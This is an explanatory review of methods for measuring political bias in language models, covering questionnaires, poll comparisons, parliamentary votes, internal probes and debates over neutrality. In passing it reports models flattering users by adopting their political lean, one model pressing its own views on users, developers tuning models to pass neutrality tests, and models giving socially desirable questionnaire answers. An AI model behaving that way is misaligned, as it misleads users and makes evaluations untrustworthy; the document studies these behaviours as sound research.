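# Measuring political bias in language models from their outputs and from their internals

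## What is being measured, and what a tester can see

A language model is politically biased when its behaviour systematically favours one party, ideology or side of a contested issue. Language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People ask these chatbots about elections and policy, so researchers, companies and governments want to know whether the answers are biased. In July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors, and developers have tuned their models against neutrality tests, as Stray, Yang and colleagues recount in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026).

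Output-only methods measure political bias using only the text a model returns. Internal-access methods also use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the numbers it computes to produce those probabilities. Both kinds of method require a definition of political bias, and the field has no common one. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledged this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

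### Four things called bias

The US federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour, shows how much the definitions can differ. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* describes a Stanford study that asked models whether the wage should rise significantly or stay the same.

In a forced-choice test, the tester asks that question and allows only two answers, raise or keep. Political bias can mean the side the model picks.

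Most users ask more open questions, such as what would happen if the minimum wage rose to $15. The model might reply with three paragraphs on workers' incomes and half a line on lost jobs. The bias here is the slant in what the model writes when nobody has told it to take a side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) mostly concerns this kind of bias. It lists five forms: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing political questions without good reason.

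A third meaning of bias is unequal treatment of opposing requests, which a tester needs two requests to detect. If a user who asks for an essay in favor of raising the minimum wage gets a careful argument, and a user who asks for an essay against it gets a few bullet points, the model has treated them unequally, whichever side it would pick itself. Anthropic calls the opposite even-handedness, meaning that matched requests from opposing sides get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

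The last meaning concerns political information inside the network. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to speak as various US lawmakers and found that numbers computed inside the models predicted how liberal or conservative each lawmaker was. Such information need not be a lean, because any model that can write plausible minimum-wage speeches for both a socialist senator and a libertarian one has to represent the difference between them.

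So a model could pick "raise" every time it had to choose, write equally good essays for both camps, and give a balanced overview to anyone who asked for one. Something close to this happens in practice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, 50 of them on public policy. They first identified each model's side through repeated forced choices. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked the model to argue for a given side, or to help a user who had already said which way they leaned. Two model judges (language models that score another model's answers) rated how far each reply favoured one side.

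When asked to argue a case, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. They differed more when users asked for help on policy questions. Three mostly went along with the user's lean, which researchers call sycophancy. Grok 4.6 pushed its own side much harder than the others did. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. But when a questionnaire forced them to choose an answer, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the same questions and Sonnet on 4%. A tester who read only the replies to users would score these two models alike and miss that difference.

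A model's internals can also diverge from its text. Ministral 14B followed the user's lean on policy almost perfectly, yet Pradhan and colleagues could still recover the side it took under forced choice. They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers fitted to predict a label, which was right 88% of the time against a baseline of 53%. By a model's "position" they mean only its answer to the forced choice. They used one English template for each kind of request, so different wording might well change the results for individual models, but the gap between the measures is too wide for wording to explain all of it.

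### How a model produces an answer

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier tokens. In a question about the minimum wage, for example, they let the numbers for "wage" reflect the "minimum" before it. The layer then does a further block of computation and adds all its results to the running list. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models that Kim and colleagues examined, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

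The activation of a layer or head is the list of numbers it computes while processing a text, and it changes with every prompt. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how each layer turns its input into its output.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

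P(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1 and every other token scores negligibly low, "Yes" gets a probability of about 73% and "No" about 27%. A setting called temperature can make these probabilities more or less even. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The same model can therefore answer the same question about the minimum wage with "Yes" on Monday and "No" on Tuesday, even though nothing in the model has changed.

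How much of this a tester can see depends on the access the developer allows.

| Point in the process | What a tester can record there | Usual name for the access |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled text | The reply, and how often each answer comes up over many runs | Black-box |
| The probabilities of the next token | The chance of "Yes" against "No", from a single run | Grey-box |
| Activations of layers and heads | The numbers behind the answer | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full |
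| Weights | The whole model, which the tester can run, inspect and alter | White-box |

These names come from the wider practice of auditing AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels as cumulative, so white-box access includes everything below it. The line between black-box and grey-box access is a little unclear for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts seeing that reasoning as grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that black-box testers sometimes see it too. Output-only methods need black-box access. Internal-access methods need a higher level, which outsiders seldom get for the leading commercial models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the exception.

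One benefit of moving down a row of the table is greater precision. *Expanding External Access* points out that probabilities let an evaluator estimate a model's tendencies directly, without repeated sampling. In the example above, a tester who sees only text and asks 100 times can estimate the 73% to within about nine percentage points either way. Narrowing that margin to one point takes roughly 7,500 runs, while a tester who can read the probabilities gets the figure from a single run.

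### Two stages of training

A chatbot's weights are trained in two different stages, and either can introduce a political lean. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and is poor at following instructions. Later training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, then optimise the model on preferences, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

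Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and classified the documents by political leaning. The pretraining collections had between 1.66 and 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. For later training stages, they could obtain data only for the OLMo 3 family, where the ratio was 6.28 for fine-tuning and 4.46 for preference training. Political documents made up about 2.5% of this later data, compared with 5.4% in pretraining. Their classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

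They also compared the stances in the training data with the models' stances on eight policy issues. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its chat versions, and the correlation with the training data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. This suggests that pretraining sets the direction and later training mostly strengthens it. But the correlations cover only eight issues, the comparison between training stages used a single model family, and no one altered the data to test whether the model's stances would change.

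*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean mainly to the later stage. It argues that aligning a model, meaning training it to behave as its developers think it should, itself pushes the model left. The two accounts are compatible, since later training could amplify a lean that it did not create. For a tester, a base model and the chatbot built on it are therefore separate things to measure. Even the finished chatbot can shift with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic found that these instructions could appreciably change how even-handed a model was.

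### One line or two axes

The simplest scale for expressing a model's political tilt is a single line from left to right. Political scientists place US lawmakers on such a line with DW-NOMINATE, a score from about -1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) that they compute from votes in Congress.

Many tests of language models use two axes instead. The Political Compass, a popular online quiz, has an economic axis from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight models under hundreds of variations in wording, language and format. Most models' average positions were in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the coordinates depended heavily on how the test was set up. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) separates an economic from a cultural dimension and draws items from the Political Compass and the World Values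 Survey, an academic questionnaire. GPT-3.5 gave opposite responses to two items on government assistance, one from each source, because they framed the issue differently.

A score on either quiz doesn't relate a model to actual parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) does this by having models vote on real parliamentary motions, then placing models and parties on the same two-dimensional map. The map comes from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate the positions of European parties. A reader who knows the parties can then see which ones a model is near.

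Any such map still simplifies political opinion. When Stray and colleagues analysed their American participants' opinions on 20 issues, the main line of disagreement ran from liberal to conservative, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. A model's answer on the minimum wage is therefore weak evidence about its answers on many other issues.

### Where to put zero

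A scale also needs a zero point, which is hard to choose for the minimum wage. One candidate is the average voter's position. Yokley (2026), in *Americans Have Broad Agreement on Economic Policy*, reported a March 2026 poll in which 77% of US adults, including 75% of Republicans, backed a federal minimum of $15. By that standard, a model that supports $15 is at the center, and one that takes no side is to the right of it. But when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters that same month whether raising the minimum wage mattered more than increasing the number of entry-level jobs, they split 44% to 43%. The average voter's position also changes over time. In 2019, Pew Research Center found that 57% of Republicans opposed the $15 minimum.

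Setting the neutral point midway between the parties gives a different result. Democrats in Congress have proposed a $17 minimum wage by 2030, according to The Washington Times (2025). If the opposing position is to leave the rate at $7.25, the midpoint is a little over $12, well below what three-quarters of the public say they want. The midpoint would also move if either party changed its position, even if the model and voters' views stayed the same.

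Testing for equal treatment doesn't require finding a political centre, because it compares a model's answer to one side with its answer to the other. Anthropic uses this reference point. OpenAI uses a related one, that a model's reasoning and coverage should stay the same however slanted the question is. But comparing answers in this way can miss bias. If a test only asked models to argue each side in turn, all six models in the study by Pradhan and colleagues would appear fair, including the one that went on to press its own view on users.

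Finally, zero could mean declining to take sides. OpenAI counts it as bias when a model voices its own political opinions, but also when it refuses to answer without justification, so the target is a full answer that takes no side. This is hard to achieve, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero.

Using different zeros can lead to opposite verdicts on the same reply. "Yes, raise it to $15" agrees with most voters, but it is left of the party midpoint and breaks the rule against taking sides. Stray and colleagues object that much of the earlier literature reports how far models are from a quiz's zero or from the spread of public opinion, although nobody has argued that either is neutral.

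### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no true zero point for political bias can be found. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are also a political position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. On the minimum wage, for example, silence suits those who want the rate to stay at $7.25. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. A model that samples its words at random could also be neutral on average and still biased in a given reply.

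The philosopher John Rawls made an older version of this argument. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, held that no one could satisfy all three at once, and thought neutrality of effect was clearly impossible.

Neutrality of effect may not be desirable for chatbots. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers a model trained to leave people's voting intentions unchanged. Such a model would have to withhold any fact or argument good enough to change someone's mind. Stray also rejects objectivity as the standard, because a writer can mislead by choosing which true statements to include.

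Fisher and colleagues reply that neutrality comes in degrees, a point they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with its own drawbacks. Refusing to answer is safe and clear but useless to the person asking. Presenting all reasonable views is fair and informative, but it makes the answer longer, and someone must decide which views are reasonable. Other options include labelling a biased answer as biased and keeping models with different leanings in use. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, similarly concedes that perfectly neutral writing is probably out of reach in practice, but says it is still worth holding writers to a "good enough" standard.

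Stray and colleagues use surveys to measure degrees of neutrality. They ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of each of several answers to a question. They discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. Of the remaining answers, they define the most neutral as the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They call this criterion maximum equal approval and tested it with 7,434 Americans. On all 20 issues, including the minimum wage, at least one answer scored above 0.6 out of 1 with both sides.

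This shows that opponents can approve of the same answer, but it does not refute the argument that neutrality is impossible. Giving both sides equal weight is a choice of values, as Stray and colleagues accept, and so is deciding who counts as a side. The argument rules out the unqualified claim that a model is neutral, but it still allows comparisons. Two testers who disagree about the right minimum wage, and about where the centre lies, can still agree that one model favours raising the wage more often than another, or that a model writes a better essay for one side than for the other.

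## Questionnaires with fixed answers

Much of the research on political bias in language models uses forced-choice questionnaires, like those used to poll voters. The studies differ mainly in where they get their statements and what they compare the answers with.

### How a test runs

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test. For each of its 62 statements, the respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", and there is no middle option.

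Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the test to 26 models. Before each statement, they told the model that it was taking a standardised test for academic research, that the test was not about its personal beliefs, and that it could return only one of four codes, such as "sd" for strongly disagree. Once the model had answered all 62 statements, a program entered the answers on the test's official website and recorded the scores. The researchers repeated this ten times for each model, clearing the conversation each time.

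Repeating the questionnaire evens out chance differences between runs. Testers also have to stop one answer from influencing the next. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes sending each statement in a separate request with no conversation history. Another solution is to shuffle the statements on each run.

The website returns a score from -10 to 10 on each of the test's two axes, with left and libertarian at the negative ends. The scoring formula is proprietary, but Chatterjee reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. On held-out sets, the reconstruction was off by about 0.003 points. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one. The remaining statement, on whether a free market requires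 restrictions on monopolies, counts towards neither.

Each economic statement carries more weight because there are so few of them. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points for a social statement. Three such changes on economic statements can therefore shift a model's economic score by more than three points.

The reconstruction also shows how a model scores if it ignores the statements. Random answers average (0, 0), the same score as a moderate's, so a small model near the centre may not be responding to the content. A model that always picks "strongly disagree" scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian.

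Most published scores are in the left-libertarian corner. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reported average scores across 24 models of -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis. It also found the models left of centre on three other political quizzes.

### Comparing a model with real respondents

To learn whom a model resembles, a tester needs questions that real people have already answered, because a coordinate doesn't show this. Opinion polls contain many such questions.

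In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. They used each model's token probabilities to calculate a share for every answer option, like the shares in a poll's results. They then compared those shares with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

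They compared two sets of shares using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one set into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The distance therefore depends on the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". Many other measures would treat the two models as equally wrong.

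Suppose a question about raising the minimum wage to $20 has four options, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The figures below are invented. To compare the model with each group, the tester calculates running totals of both sets of answer shares from left to right, adds up the gaps between the two totals at each option, and divides by 3, the largest distance possible with four options.

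| | Share choosing each option | Running totals | Gaps from the model | Sum of gaps ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 | | |
| Democrats | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.083 |
| Republicans | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5 |

So the model is six times as far from Republicans as from Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so that a higher score means closer agreement, and average over all the questions:

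alignment = average over questions of [1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (number of options − 1)]

In the example, the model's alignment is 0.917 with Democrats and 0.5 with Republicans.

The measure penalises a model for giving more uniform answers than the group it is compared with, as well as for leaning differently. A model that always strongly agreed would give the Democrats' most common answer, but its distance from them would be 0.25, three times that of the model in the table, because half of the Democrats chose other answers.

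This happened with text-davinci-003, then a recent OpenAI model. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates rather than the spread of views within either group. Its alignment was 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with people who called themselves very conservative. The base model ada was closest to moderates, at 0.822. All 60 groups were closer to the US public than any of the nine models was. The lean of text-davinci-003 also varied by topic, and on religion it was closest to conservatives.

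### Comparing a model with its own impersonations

A tester without survey data can have the model generate answers to compare against. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, gave ChatGPT the Political Compass statements 100 times, in a new random order each time. They repeated this while telling it to answer as an average Democrat, and again as an average Republican. The University of East Anglia dates the work to spring 2023, when the chatbot ran on version 3.5.

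Across the 62 statements, ChatGPT's ordinary answers correlated at 0.957 with its answers as a Democrat and at -0.118 with its answers as a Republican. The Republican correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the ordinary answers were unrelated to the Republican ones rather than opposed to them. The ordinary answers also correlated at 0.97 with ChatGPT's answers as a Lula supporter in Brazil and at 0.98 with its answers as a Labour supporter in Britain. As a check, Motoki and colleagues asked 62 questions with no political content, on which ChatGPT's ordinary answers matched both American personas about equally well.

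They argue that the flaws of the Political Compass matter little for this design, because they compared each answer with another answer to the same statement and didn't need the test's coordinates. The method requires only that people's answers depend on their politics.

Another weakness of the method is that the "Democrat" and "Republican" answers are based on ChatGPT's impressions of such people. When Motoki and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as a member of the military, a group that leans Republican in the United States, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican. They took this as more evidence of bias, but it could equally mean that ChatGPT's impersonations are poor, which would make the main comparison less reliable too.

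### Statements from an academic survey

Faulborn and colleagues, in *Only a Little to the Left*, object to the Political Compass statements themselves. The test's makers have published little about how they wrote the statements or who they tested them on. Some statements are loaded, and one, about whether astrology explains many things, has no obvious bearing on politics. The paper adds items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used and documented for decades, bringing the total to 89 statements.

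They also wanted a score that would count only consistent leanings. If a model agrees with a statement and then agrees with its opposite, they don't regard it as biased. For the left-wing statements, they take the share of answers that agree and subtract the share that disagree. They do the same for the right-wing statements, and combine the two:

bias = (right-wing score − left-wing score) / 2

The bias score runs from -1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so it scores 0.5 on them. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, so it scores -0.3 on those. Its bias is (-0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = -0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides, so its bias is zero.

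The team gave 11 models 30 versions of each statement, three times each, and collected 88,110 responses. Most of the prompts let the model write freely, and a trained classifier then labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The team discarded about a third of the responses because the classifier labelled them with low confidence.

No model was clearly on the right. In all three open model families, the versions trained to follow instructions were further left than the base models, which scored around zero. GPT-4 was also fairly close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left. GPT-3.5 appeared more biased on the Political Compass statements than on the World Values Survey items.

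The choice of questionnaire also changed the order of the models. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.60 means that switching questionnaires reverses which model is further left in one pair out of five. The models date from around 2023, so their individual scores are mostly of historical interest, but there is little reason to expect the two questionnaires to be interchangeable for newer models.

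### Votes on real motions

Even a well-made survey contains only the issues that somebody chose to include. Chen and Elderson Nosti avoided this by using every motion that came to a vote in a given period. Their benchmark has 2,701 motions from the Netherlands (2022 to 2024), 10,584 from Norway (2018 to 2024) and 2,480 from Spain (2016 to 2025), and it records how each party voted. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it. They told the model to reply "for" or "against", and for Spain they also allowed it to abstain.

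In all three countries, the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with conservative and far-right ones, such as PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Two models built for Norwegian and Spanish showed the same pattern. When the prompt attributed a motion to a party without changing the motion's text, the names of right-wing parties reduced support most consistently.

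Chen and Elderson Nosti placed the models on the Chapel Hill map of parties by fitting a regression that predicts a party's position from its votes. On parties left out of the fitting, the regression explained between 81% and 97% of the variation in the experts' ratings. They then applied it to the models' votes.

The map is less clear-cut than the agreement rates. In the Netherlands, the models scored between about 4 and 6 on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). On the cultural scale they scored 5 or 6, close to the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 or 2. Yet the Socialists and the Party for the Animals were among the parties the models agreed with most often.

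One possible explanation is that the regression was fitted to about a dozen disciplined parties, and a model whose votes are partly erratic will probably end up near the middle of any map based on those parties. The agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that tends to vote "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. In many parliaments those are opposition parties, which have nothing to lose by supporting them. Comparing the model with a hypothetical member who votes for every motion would show how much of the agreement is political.

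The benchmark covers far more issues than any quiz, and its results are easy to interpret for anyone who follows Dutch, Norwegian or Spanish politics. But most of the models tested were small, and the commercial ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are now old.

### Three questionnaires, one set of models

Sakhawat and colleagues audited more recent models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the Political Compass and two other online quizzes, SapplyValues (46 statements) and 8 Values (70 statements), for a total of 780 completed questionnaires.

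On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models had average scores in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was slightly on the authoritarian side. Differences between models accounted for between 88% and 96% of the variation on each axis, so little of it came from chance differences between runs.

Stable scores can still be wrong, and the three quizzes sometimes gave contradictory results for the same model.

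| | Political Compass | SapplyValues | 8 Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 on economics | -0.44 (just left of centre) | +1.50 (right) | 47.8% for equality (just towards markets) |
| GPT-5 on liberty and authority | -6.07 (strongly libertarian) | +1.67 (authoritarian) | 63.4% for liberty |

The problem with GPT-5 is part of a wider pattern. Across the models, the Political Compass's social score had almost no correlation (0.05) with SapplyValues' authority score, but a much stronger one (-0.64) with its cultural progressivism score. A strongly libertarian score on the Political Compass may therefore mostly reflect progressive views on culture, which are weak evidence of how much power the model would give the state. Even the two quizzes' economic scores had a correlation of only 0.55.

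Sakhawat and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted how the models judged news. The models rated the political slant of about 1,000 articles, and a model's economic score had no relation to its errors on economic news (a correlation of 0.065). The study measured errors against ratings of whole news outlets rather than individual articles. This crude measure could have hidden a weak relation, but probably not a strong one.

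### Whether items written for people work on models

All of these tests rely on an assumption from research on people, that an answer reflects an underlying attitude. When someone agrees that the government should reduce income differences, a pollster expects the attitude behind that answer to affect the person's other answers too, and perhaps their vote. Survey researchers check such assumptions on large human samples, but the assumptions may not hold for a language model.

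Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, though with questionnaires and tasks on personality and risk-taking rather than politics. They treat each answer as the sum of a trait, random noise and a response bias, which is a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content. To separate this bias from the trait, a tester needs pairs of statements that measure the trait in opposite directions.

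A political version might use "the government should do more to reduce income differences" and "the government already does too much to reduce them", on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A committed left-winger answers 5 and 1. The lean is half the difference between the answers, which is 2. The response bias is the distance between their average and the midpoint of the scale, which is zero because both are 3. A model that answers 4 and 4 has a lean of zero and a response bias of one point towards agreeing. With only the first statement, that model would have looked left-wing.

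Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality inventory. People who agreed more with statements in one direction agreed less with their opposites (correlations between -0.69 and -0.82), whereas models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with the other (0.61 to 0.81). Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. Five models gave the same answer to every item. Commercial models showed less response bias than open ones, but they did not match people overall.

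Given these figures, the stability that Sakhawat and colleagues found may not reflect consistent political views, since a model with a fixed habit of agreeing would also get very similar scores on all ten runs.

These results concern the differences between models, so a left lean that nearly all models share could still be real. The scoring in *Only a Little to the Left* cancels out a habit of agreeing, and its instruction-tuned models still came out on the left. Models don't always have a habit of agreeing, either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models in English, German and Polish and found that they tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant. On the Political Compass, constant disagreement pushes the social score towards authoritarian, so a bias towards disagreeing would hide some of a libertarian lean rather than create one.

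Questionnaire answers may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the values of eight open models, first from questionnaires and then from how likely each model was to give certain replies to everyday requests. The rankings from two questionnaires about values had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but the correlation between questionnaires and everyday replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire results, by contrast, did predict which of the same replies they identified with.

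Song and colleagues think that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the items to make the subject less obvious, the answers became less consistent. The subject of a political statement is usually at least as obvious, so rewriting political items in this way would probably also make the answers less consistent, although this study did not test that.

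Some researchers consider this standard, called measurement invariance, too strict. It requires that the same score reflect the same amount of a trait in every group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that a widely used index of human values fails this test between countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. That is a reasonable defence of imperfect comparisons, but a weaker one for a questionnaire on which most of the differences between models come from a habit of saying yes or no.

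Letting models answer in their own words may help. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes and found that answers to related items correlated more as they do in people when the models could write freely than when they had to pick an option.

### Refusals, weak items and forced answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the tester must decide how to handle refusals. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates near 30% for standard human questionnaires, but Santurkar and colleagues found rates as low as 1% to 2%. In the parliamentary benchmark, unusable answers were almost always below 1%, except for Mistral 7B, which gave them on 15% of the Dutch motions.

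When refusals are common, the way testers handle them can change the result. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to six statements out of ten, scored -1 each, and refuses the other four. The average is -1 if the tester drops the refusals and -0.6 if the tester counts them as neutral. *AuAu* replaced each refusal with the model's average answer to the same item on other runs, and used the neutral score only if the model refused every time. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the distance calculation and reported them separately, which is probably better because readers may want to know about them.

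Testers can also suppress neutral answers without meaning to distort the results. Two of the quizzes in the 26-model audit have a neutral option, but the prompt told models to use it only when they could not reasonably judge the statement. This instruction spreads out the scores and makes a cautious model look more opinionated.

The Political Compass has been online since 2001 with little apparent revision, so some of its items cover disputes that have faded, and it misses newer ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* acknowledges that the test's official translations may not be equivalent. A model that seems further left in one language may therefore just be responding to differences between the translations.

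Left-right questionnaires such as the Political Compass also cannot detect some kinds of bias, such as siding with a particular government. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes, mostly outside the United States. DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, including those on Tibet and Xinjiang, while the other models mostly opposed it.

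These questionnaires are also artificial, since people rarely ask a chatbot to respond to a statement with only "sd". A model may take a side only because the tester allowed no other kind of answer, as Muse Glimmer did in the study by Pradhan and colleagues. Small changes to the prompt can also change a model's forced answers.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed-answer questionnaires on the usual grounds that they are a consistent and practical way to compare many models, though it accepts that they leave out much of what a model would say in an open reply. It also cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires.

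The defence of questionnaires is convincing on the direction of the lean. Quizzes, an academic survey and parliamentary votes all put most models left of centre, even though they have few statements in common. The defence is weaker on comparisons between models, which it is meant to support. Questionnaires disagree about which models are further left, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that response bias distorts these comparisons most. Testers can reduce the problem by pairing every statement with its opposite and varying the order of the answers. A developer can give this balanced questionnaire to two versions of a model to learn whether its forced answers have changed, but would have to read its ordinary replies to know whether users will see a difference.

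## Experiments that change the wording or the person asking

A questionnaire score depends on the test as well as the model. To separate their effects, researchers keep the statements fixed, change one feature of the test and ask again. Pollsters have long done the same with people. As *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) recounts, they give each half of a sample a different wording, and they know that answers also shift with the interviewer.

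### Forced and free answers

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that gave the Political Compass test to language models. Ten of the studies forced the model to pick an option, and only three went beyond repeating the same prompt to test whether the result was stable.

The team first showed ten models the statements and the four options without an instruction to choose. Five of the models, including all the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the study, picked an option for at most one of the 62 statements. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one about three-quarters of the time. Among 100 of the unusable replies, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 were refusals. When the prompt added that the user would lose their job unless the model chose, GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 mostly didn't, and Llama 2 largely stopped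 giving usable answers.

The next experiment tested ten near-identical wordings on the two models that complied best. GPT-3.5 scored (-3.2, -4.4) when told to "state" its opinion and (-1.5, -1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statement. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 scores on the same website. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant across all ten wordings.

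Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. The researchers describe the result as a shift to the libertarian right, but because every switch was towards disagreement, it looks more like a tendency to agree that is present only when the models are given multiple-choice options.

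These models are long out of date, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reused the ten wordings on four newer open-weight models. Wording significantly changed every model's economic score, while settings such as temperature barely mattered. They also fine-tuned the models on eight datasets, four political and four not, and both kinds shifted the scores about equally often. Reading scientific summaries would not normally change a person's politics, so it is hard to interpret such shifts as changes of opinion.

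### Three hundred versions of one test

If every wording gives a different score, a tester can sample many wordings and average the scores. Chatterjee and colleagues did this in September 2026 with eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, varying eight features of the test.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Opening text (none, or one of five notes about the test) | 6 |
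| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
| Answer labels (such as A–D or 1–4) | 4 |
| Order of the options and labels | 4 |
| Length of the political role given to the model | 2 |
| Wording of that role | 5 |

The last two features apply only when the tester tells the model to play a role, such as a libertarian. The eight features allow 134,400 combinations, too many to run. The team drew 300 for each model and role using Latin hypercube sampling, which makes every version of every feature appear about equally often. Each language, for instance, appeared about 21 times. The study also ran each model at three levels of quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory.

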